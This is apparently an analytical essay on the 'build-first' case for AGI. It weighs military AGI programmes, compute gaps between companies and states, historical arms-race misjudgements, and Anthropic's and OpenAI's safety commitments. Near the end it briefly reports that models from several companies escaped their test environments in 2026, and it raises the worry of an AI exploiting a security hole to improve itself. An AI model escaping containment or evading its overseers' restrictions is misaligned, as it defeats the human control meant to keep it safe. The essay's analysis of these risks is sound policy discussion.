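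No public programme of this kind has followed. Instead, a year later, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, required the secretary of defence to set up a committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI, but the section does not order anyone to build it. The committee must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, examine how commanders could override such systems, and assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, and the committee ends that December.

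In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed, though the law did not require an announcement. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required only quarterly meetings, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due. They think it could push the department to prepare for AGI or could become a formality.

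The same act requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have few users. If the military did train an advanced model in secret, the model could therefore fall outside the assessment. The Pentagon also has little spare capacity for oversight. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

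The strongest official language about a race is in the Department of War's January 2026 strategy memorandum, but the race it describes is mainly to put AI into use. Its message to commanders is that "speed wins", and it refers to an "AI arms race". That phrase comes from a passage about designing military systems so that staff can replace components as fast as companies improve them. Elsewhere, the memorandum describes the American lead as one in "integrating this technology".

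The memorandum's orders fit this reading. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He launched seven projects, including one to test AI in new ways of fighting, one to develop AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles, and one to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". He also promised more computing power, but meant to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors were already spending. None of the seven projects is meant to train a frontier model. The memorandum's classified annex could include such a project, but the department's strategy is built around buying the latest commercial models, which suggests that it does not expect to make better ones.

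The White House has also preferred to work through companies. When it announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry in September 2026, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### What is known of the Chinese army

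Most of these American plans assume that China is racing too. The Chinese government said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and it has long had a policy of bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. Basumallik and colleagues describe China as pursuing AI capabilities to rival those of the United States.

In one well-documented case, a Chinese military institution adapted an American company's model. In 2024 researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. They had made it by retraining an early version of Meta's open-weight model Llama, which required neither a frontier laboratory nor Meta's permission.

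This is evidence that the Chinese army wants AI and will adapt whatever it can get, but not that there is a military project to train AGI. China's investment in computer chips doesn't show that either, because a government worried about sanctions, industry or conventional weapons would make the same investment. Congress evidently considered the question open, since it told its steering committee to assess "any pursuit or development" of AGI by adversaries.

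### A forecast of who builds first

The most careful attempt to quantify the premise is a forecasting study, *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*. It concerns AIR-10, an AI system that would speed up leading teams' research on better algorithms and new designs tenfold. In principle, judges could test for it with a blind comparison of what some teams achieved in ten weeks without modern AI and what others achieved in one week with the new system. Such a system could set off an intelligence explosion, so it is close to the goal that early supporters of the build-first plan had in mind.

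The organisers counted a project as government-led only if the US government both decided when to start and stop developing the system and acquired the finished model to use as it saw fit. A law giving the government a copy of any powerful model would not count, nor would a power to halt a dangerous training run.

Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part in a three-hour online workshop. The policy experts had experience in places including the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and AI companies. Participants made their forecasts alone, then saw each other's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and revised their answers. Assuming that somebody in the United States builds the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035, they put the chance of a government-led project at 34 per cent on average. They divided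 that 34 per cent as follows.

| Form of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates several laboratories | 14% |
| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds it from start to finish | 4% |
| The government takes over a company's project partway through | 4% |
| The government legally compels a company to build it | 3% |

On average, the participants gave a 46 per cent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would be in control if the government led. Multiplying this by their average estimate of the chance that the government leads gives roughly a 16 per cent chance that one of them controls the first AIR-10. An army laboratory is much less likely to do all the work itself, since the participants gave government laboratories of all kinds only a 4 per cent chance of doing so. Four participants thought these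 laboratories were far behind industry in computing power and especially in talent.

Participants who expected a larger government role pointed to China and to past government projects. Others thought the government would prefer to support private firms, or would move too slowly if AIR-10 arrived within a few years. Three expected the government to acquire an advanced system after a company had built it, which the definition excludes. If speed is the obstacle, each year of private progress without a government project makes such a project less likely to be first.

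The figures are rough, with participants' 90 per cent ranges running on average from 11 to 61 per cent. The experts averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28, and discussion changed few minds. The organisers had also collected 35 American innovations in five groups and worked out what share of each group the government had led. The share was 78 per cent for very expensive projects, 63 per cent for ambitious technical projects, 57 per cent for technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40 per cent for technologies that spread through the whole economy, and 23 per cent for earlier advances in AI. A statistical model that weighted the groups equally gave a 59 per cent chance for AIR-10. The participants' forecasts stayed well below that, though eight of the eleven raised theirs after seeing the data.

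Other predictions vary just as much. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, while users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 13 per cent chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI".

The study's question is also narrower than the premise. A military could build AIR-10 a year after a company and still do great harm, and a foreign military could build it first. More importantly, the participants forecast what will happen in a world with safety-focused companies, while the premise is about what militaries would do if those companies stepped aside. The Pentagon's experience with Anthropic suggests that it would first turn to another company, and would build its own AI only if it ran out of willing suppliers.

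### Rivals who were not racing

In the best-known race of this kind, the race to build an atomic bomb, Germany was the feared rival but had dropped out. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Szilard had kept the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret for years because of the danger. He and many colleagues came to support an American bomb because they feared that Hitler would otherwise have the only one. Theirs was an early build-first plan, but the US Army ran the Manhattan Project and owned the result. In its most expensive year, the project cost about 0.4 per cent of US economic output.

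In June 1942, before American physicists had achieved their first chain reaction, Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts this decision and argues that the American project was not needed to deter Hitler, did not deter him, and mainly made nuclear weapons arrive sooner.

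The Americans did not know this in 1942, but in November 1944, while there was still time to stop, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the project to deter a German bomb, left Los Alamos at the end of that year after hearing that the Germans had given up. He later recalled that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had said months earlier that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. The others continued, and in August 1945 the United States used the bomb on Japan, which had no serious bomb programme.

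Hitler's decision not to pursue an atomic bomb weakens the claim that a particular enemy is bound to build a weapon because it would be useful, but it does much less to weaken the claim that some army would have built one eventually. He declined because of the cost and the delay, and a Germany at peace might have chosen differently. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Timing still matters a great deal for the build-first plan, because if the feared rival is ten years away, a project that rushes to beat it gives up years of safety work for nothing.

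American analysts made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October, an official US panel warned of a "missile gap". Air Force and CIA analysts expected the Soviets to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty.

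Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, saw that the Americans had misjudged Soviet intentions as well as the number of Soviet missiles. The Soviets could have built many more missiles in those years but had chosen not to, so they were probably not seeking the power to disarm the United States in a surprise attack. By then the Americans had sped up their own missile programme in response to a threat that barely existed.

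The Soviet biological weapons programme is better evidence for the premise. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and his administration destroyed them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet leadership then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, in secret and in breach of the treaty. It assumed that the Americans were ahead and would cheat, which may be part of the reason. The American decision shows that militaries do not build every weapon they can, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building these.

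If the Soviet leaders had known what the Americans were doing, they would have had one less reason to build, though perhaps not no reason. A safety-focused project would probably be no better informed. A small private group has no spy satellites or agents, so it has to rely on governments and military contractors for information about foreign armies, and some of those governments and contractors have an interest in making the threat look large.

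People remember these cases because the fear turned out to be wrong, so they do not show that feared rivals are usually harmless. American analysts made the opposite error about the Soviet atomic bomb, which took four years when some had expected it to take a decade. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, warns that people who turn to history in uncertain times tend to find a reassuring story, such as the one in which the powers managed the nuclear arms race. The warning also applies to the story in which the enemy was never racing, since that is reassuring too.

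### Electricity or the bomb

The Manhattan Project was also an unusual way to develop a military technology. Armies depend on electricity and steel, but no government set up a secret national project to invent them, and private firms still produce much of both. A stealth bomber needs electricity and jet engines, yet a country that has both cannot copy the bomber without its blueprints and engineers. Governments can therefore leave most of the supply chain open and keep only the last few steps secret. If AI works the same way, an army could buy a general model and add its own secret data, plans and weapons without having to control the model's development.

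Computing is a less convincing example of private development. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and private firms took the lead only later. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* also reports that the state led 57 per cent of the historical projects in its data with both civilian and military uses, which counts against the idea that the state normally stays out. AI differs in who is doing the work now. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, argues that governments have already lost the chance to monopolise it, because the main developers, the intellectual property and the investment are private. In 1942 the US government could assemble the leading physicists for the Manhattan Project, but a government starting a similar AI project today would have to recruit researchers from companies that are already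 trying to build the same thing.

Gibbons argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. She finds one comparison useful because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president who can order a nuclear launch alone or the head of an AI company who releases a powerful model. But a nuclear weapon kills directly, while much of the harm from a model comes later, when other people use it maliciously. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent of releasing a powerful capability for anyone to use and improve. An army that wanted a bomb had to build one or get one from another state, but ChatBIT's makers could download most of what they needed.

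Whether advanced AI is more like electricity or a bomb depends on what form it takes. A model that is of little use in war without secret data and specialised equipment resembles electricity, and armies can remain customers. A single system that could plan a war, design the weapons and break into the enemy's computers would be closer to a bomb. A government would have strong reasons to keep such a system away from everyone else, including the company that made it, and Tomasik's prediction would become much more plausible. Today's models are still mostly of the first kind, but they are becoming more capable of doing all these tasks on their own.

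For now, an army is more likely to get advanced AI by buying it from a company or adapting an open-weight model than by developing it in its own laboratories. A safety-focused project that wants to prevent this would achieve little by reaching AGI before the army if another company reached it a few months later and sold it to the army.

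## How a safety-focused project could get ahead of a state programme

The third premise of the build-first plan is that a safety-focused project can reach AGI before a military or narrow group does. In 2000 this was ambitious, since the Singularity Institute planned to start with about $100,000 and any government could have outspent it many times over. Private companies have since overtaken governments in almost every input to a frontier model. Some of those companies began as safety-focused projects, and if they still are, the premise now looks much stronger.

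### Computers, money and people

A developer's main resource is compute, the amount of calculation its chips can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Companies' total capacity grew 2.7 times a year, while that of governments and universities grew 1.8 times. If companies start with four times as much as the public sector and both rates hold, a year later the ratio is

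4 × 2.7 / 1.8 = 6,

and after two years it is nine to one.

The gap may already be wider than four to one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the public share at only about 15 per cent, because some machines have both public and private owners. Its data cover just 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, but companies publicise their machines less than governments do, so the missing machines are probably mostly private. But a government can also rent computers from a cloud company.

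Governments lost their lead in AI supercomputers only recently. In June 2023 the most powerful one that Pilz and colleagues knew of was Frontier, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with hardware worth about $600 million. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Musk's xAI had built in Tennessee with 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion. In 2003 Hibbard had guessed that the most powerful systems would run on five-billion-dollar computers, which was close.

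Military budgets for AI are small compared with the AI industry's spending. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones and other vehicles, and its July 2025 contracts with four AI companies were worth at most $200 million each. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and estimates that the whole industry spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres.

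Armies also struggle to compete for AI researchers. The general pay scale for US civil servants tops out just under $200,000 a year, while Meta offered leading researchers very large pay packages in 2025. Even Meta had trouble reaching the frontier. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to a shortage of leading researchers. An army could have the same problem even if it had plenty of chips.

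A safety-focused project could also move faster than a state programme. The Pentagon normally starts planning a budget about two years before it spends the money. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would rise about elevenfold while an army waited two years for the money to match today's.

China's developers have much less compute than American ones. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia had computing power equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Huawei is China's biggest designer of AI chips, but the campus had only about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. By 27 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus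 2* listed the American site at the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s. The estimate for Horinger is between 5 and 6 per cent of that figure.

Horinger may not be China's largest site. Cottier and Bye thought two others might match or slightly exceed it. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a far larger site, which uses only Chinese chips, and switched on part of it. But based on the figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Horinger provides fewer than 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, a full gigawatt would provide about a third as many H100-equivalents as Colossus 2 has.

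### If a state chose to spend

Governments could choose to do more than they have so far. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of US output, which today would be roughly $130 billion a year. Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, and at that price $130 billion would buy about 3.7 million chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025. One year of such spending could therefore buy the US government about as much compute as those three companies had then.

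The US government would not get the computing power quickly. It would need buildings and electricity as well as chips, and companies have already ordered most of the chips that factories can make. Meanwhile, OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year. The government could use emergency powers to put its own orders first and could recruit researchers from the companies, but taking the industry's chips and staff would be close to taking over the industry. The government could probably catch up if it were determined to, but mainly by drawing on the companies it was trying to overtake.

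China is limited more by chips than by money. American export controls prevent Huawei from buying the best manufacturing equipment, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that by March 2026 Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its two main AI chips. Even if all of these were the more powerful model, they would equal about 1.1 million H100s, less than Colossus 2 has by itself. China also has imported Nvidia chips and can rent computers abroad, and its government could more easily order companies to pool what they have. A pooled project would be much stronger than any Chinese project today, though probably still behind the largest American companies.

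### Whether a secret programme could already be ahead

These comparisons cover only what outsiders can see, and states have kept important discoveries secret before. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. This idea, called public-key cryptography, now protects most internet traffic. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Academics published the idea in 1976 and a method essentially the same as Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal until 1997 that it had been first.

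American cryptographers had an even longer lead. By 1974, researchers at IBM knew of a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Academics rediscovered it about fifteen years later. For most of that time, an outsider who judged the state of the art by published research would have been wrong.

These are hard cases for the third premise, but the discoveries needed only a few mathematicians and very little equipment. A frontier model needs a data centre, which gives off a lot of heat. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity by counting and measuring the cooling units in satellite images and working out how much heat they could remove. They concluded that one group of buildings probably held no powerful AI chips because it had so few cooling towers. They could also tell which buildings were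 running from water vapour above a tower and from coloured "ghosts" in the images where fans were turning. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023 and the first building began operating around June 2025, so a rival watching the site would have had about twenty months' warning.

The method has limits. Even for Horinger, a single site they knew about, Cottier and Bye's 90 per cent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. An army could also spread its training over several ordinary-looking sites, as companies reportedly did for some earlier models, or rent space in a commercial data centre. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute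 unless it requires compute suppliers to identify their customers.

A secret idea could also make up for a shortage of chips. To get the results of Colossus 2 from a site like Horinger, a state would need methods about eighteen times as efficient as everyone else's. Such a discovery would be remarkable but possible. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. A halt in publishing would be a weaker clue now, because AI companies already keep many of their methods secret.

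A secret programme that is far ahead therefore seems unlikely but possible. It would need either a huge hidden stock of chips or a breakthrough that thousands of well-paid researchers elsewhere had missed, and either way it would have to stay secret while companies tried to hire its staff. A secret programme a few months behind the frontier is much more plausible, and would be enough to threaten a project with a small lead.

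### A small team with a deeper theory

The Singularity Institute originally hoped that a few people who understood intelligence better than anyone else could build AI on cheap computers. It hoped their theory would make up for their lack of money and also let them predict what the machine would do. The GCHQ example is encouraging about the money, since three employees there needed no large budget to find what became the basis of internet security.

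The Institute never built its AI. Other developers reached the frontier with fairly general methods and ever larger computers. According to Pilz and colleagues, the compute behind notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even the lower rate gives about a billionfold increase in fifteen years. Ideas still mattered. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier while spending much less than its American rivals, partly through better design. But DeepSeek also had thousands of chips, and it published its methods, so its rivals could use them.

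A small team would need an idea good enough to make up for having far less computing power than its competitors. To match OpenAI, which had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, a team with 10,000 would have to get 170 times as much out of each chip. It would lose that advantage if OpenAI learned the idea. This route could still work if there is a very different and far more efficient way to build AI, and if whoever finds it cares about safety and can keep it secret. Nobody can rule that out, but it is a poor basis for a plan.

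### Persuading researchers to hold back

A project can also get ahead by slowing its rivals. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard's 2012 dialogue, Hibbard thought AI development could not be slowed, because businesses wanted to cut costs, investors and politicians wanted an advantage, and armies wanted to understand the battlefield. Muehlhauser agreed that slowing it would be hard, but thought that a few people were doing the most promising work on AGI. If some of them realised that each advance brought forward the deadline for solving the safety problem, key insights might arrive years or decades later. He argued that someone else would have discovered general relativity without Einstein, but perhaps not for several decades.

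Some scientists have changed their minds about their work. Szilard moved from physics to biology after the atomic bomb, and Yudkowsky reversed his position on AI. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but the project finished the bomb without him. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Google kept building AI, but his warnings probably changed public opinion more than his research would have changed the company if he had stayed.

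Muehlhauser's argument was better in 2012, when few people were working on AGI. Several companies and many thousands of researchers now know how to train a frontier model, and an employer can replace most of those who leave. Persuasion also works best on people who already worry about safety. If they resign from every company, the least worried researchers will build the next model. They may instead strengthen a careful company if they leave only the careless ones. A safety-focused project would therefore do better to recruit its rivals' worried staff than to ask them to give up AI altogether.

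Muehlhauser also suggested that governments treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he saw that this could start an arms race.

### A company at the frontier

A commercial company can afford to work at the frontier by selling each model to fund the next. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for better computers, which produce more capable AI, which attracts users and further investment. A careful company at the frontier can also study the most advanced models and show others how to handle them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He believes that the dangers of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, so when many people are building it, how they do it matters enormously.

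Operating as a business has worked better than any other way of getting ahead. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed money for computers. Its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. No known government laboratory has a model comparable to theirs.

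Anthropic can also claim some influence on other developers and on lawmakers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the policy's principles helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is the company's own assessment of its influence, but the other frameworks and the laws do exist. An institute without a frontier model might not have had the same effect.

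The main objection is that the cycle also speeds up everyone else. When a model succeeds, investors expect the next one to be valuable and fund rivals as well. In 2026 Anthropic even agreed to pay a rival directly, renting all of the original Colossus and part of Colossus 2 from Musk's company for up to $15 billion a year, which Musk can spend on his own AI. So far the plan has produced several builders close together, all moving faster than they would have alone, rather than a comfortable lead for a careful one.

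### A company that sells nothing until it is done

Ilya Sutskever tried to avoid this problem. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that customers and product launches would not distract or rush it. Selling nothing would also do less to advertise the technology to rivals.

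Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025, although it had no revenue. That summer Gross left for Meta, which had earlier tried to buy the company. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said the company had raised about $3 billion. He thought its disadvantage in research compute was smaller than it seemed, because larger companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Even so, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025 alone.

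A company without products avoids pressure from customers but still faces it from investors, who presumably expect large returns from the superintelligence. Outsiders also find it very hard to judge such a company, because they have no model to test. In the same interview, Sutskever said he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to prepare for something they have not seen. If he is right, releasing nothing until the superintelligence is finished deprives both the company and the public of useful warnings. At the time of the interview, nobody had shown whether the company's approach could reach the frontier.

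### Joining whoever is ahead

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 proposed a different way for a careful project to win. OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The leader would gain OpenAI's researchers and computers, and could use the larger lead to be more careful. The two projects would also stop pushing each other to hurry.

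OpenAI has never invoked the promise. Its board considered something similar in November 2023, when it discussed a merger with Anthropic just after dismissing Sam Altman. The merger did not happen, and Altman returned within days.

The promise is hardest to keep when it would be most useful. OpenAI would have to agree that a rival was ahead and careful enough, and companies that split up over safety are unlikely to agree on which is more careful. When several developers are close together, each can also believe that it will soon be ahead. Keeping the promise would now be very expensive as well, since investors have paid for a share in a company that might win and would be left with a share in one that was helping a rival.

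Joining forces also makes domination easier. Two careful projects can watch each other, and employees who object to what one is doing can move to the other. If they merge, the public has to trust whoever controls the combined project. The charter's promise reduces the risk of an accident caused by rushing, but makes it more important that the leader is public-spirited.

### A public project of several countries

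Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle-sized powers, such as European countries, Canada and South Korea, build frontier AI together, because none of them can afford to stay at the frontier alone. They expect the largest training run to cost about $6.6 billion by 2028 and the largest computing cluster about $20.6 billion, and a serious developer also needs to run many experiments. But training is a fixed cost, so a model shared by ten countries costs little more to train than a model for one.

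The partners would also pool researchers and data. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues think many would return for good pay, powerful computers and a project they believed in. They cite the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. They recommend a few central laboratories under managers who can act without waiting for every government to agree.

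The count of 87 is generous, since it includes researchers who left long ago and may want to stay in California. Speed is a more serious problem. The proposal relied on five European "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, by 2027. If the chips are as powerful as Nvidia's recent B200, the five together would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, less than Colossus 2 already has. At the current pace, the record for computing power would more than triple in another year. Joint projects between governments are also often late. Abecassis and colleagues list ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, among their precedents. Seven partners agreed to build it in 2006, and it is still years from running a full experiment.

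They accept that the partnership could not match American spending in the short term and would still depend on American chips. They think it could be valuable without leading, because its members would have a model that no foreign company could withdraw. That is a good reason for Europe to build one, but it does not support the third premise, which requires a safety-focused project to build advanced AI first.

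It is also unclear whether the project would be safety-focused. Abecassis and colleagues want it to develop AI responsibly, but their main aims are sovereignty, prosperity and national security, and they expect it to strengthen its members' military capabilities. Such a project might be more careful than a single army and answer to more voters, but it would still be a group of states building AI partly for their armed forces.

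### Whether the leaders stayed safety-focused

Of these routes, only the commercial company has taken projects with a declared safety purpose to the frontier. The third premise therefore depends heavily on whether OpenAI and Anthropic are still the kind of project the plan was meant to put ahead.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, but its financial obligations mean it has to keep growing, whatever its founders believe. Fortune (November 2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. The company had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter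 rate. On 19 November it sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest public offering on record, as the Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

Its safety policy has changed as well. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in binding promises "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had done less than it hoped, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements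 alone. For example, it cited a finding that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is currently impossible.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

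That leaves out the case where a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it does not promise to. The build-first plan exists to deal with this case, and a supporter could defend the new policy on the plan's own terms, since a careful company that stops while a careless one continues may only change who wins. But a company that had stopped caring about safety could use the same reasoning to carry on. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

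There is also evidence in Anthropic's favour. It gave up Pentagon business rather than drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished, almost three months early, an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards against biological weapons. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The timing suggests that it was not acting only for its new shareholders. However, a pause in general release does not stop Anthropic from training stronger models or using them in its own research, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin.

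Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, suggests that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. That seems a fair description of Anthropic. It still spends money and gives up business for safety, so it is reasonable to call it a safety-focused project, but it now decides for itself, case by case, how much to give up.

The evidence about OpenAI is less favourable. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led its team working on how to control superintelligence, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (October 2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides.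 OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

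Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a secrecy rule while doing useful safety work. A project that wants to stay ahead needs such rules, since a leaked method helps every rival, including the armies it hopes to beat. But outsiders can judge whether a project is still careful only if its staff can talk to organisations like METR. The dismissals make that judgement harder, though they do not prove that OpenAI has abandoned safety, which remains part of its declared purpose.

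## What caution costs in a race

The fourth premise of the build-first plan is that a safety-focused project can reach AGI first without giving up its caution. Precautions take time, and a project that spends too long on them will lose. In 2008, Legg doubted that a project that solved safety first could win, and thought it would probably miss important things if it had no concrete design for an AGI. Another reader hoped that a careful team could finish its theory just as somebody else was finishing an AGI, and that the two could be combined. That would work only if the faster team wanted the theory and the theory fit a machine built without it.

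In a later discussion, a commenter suggested a compromise. A team could build AI systems somewhat smarter than people, keep them from making improvements to themselves, and have them design a Friendly AI along with a safety proof that people could check. A team with a lead of about a year over a reckless rival would have time to wait for the proof. The commenter thought this safer than refusing to build any AGI until the proof existed, because the team would be more likely to gain the lead and keep it. A critic asked what would stop such a system from finding a security hole and improving itself anyway. That worry is no longer hypothetical, since models from several companies escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

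### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the dilemma mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winning team's safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

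Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with no enmity does not mind which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

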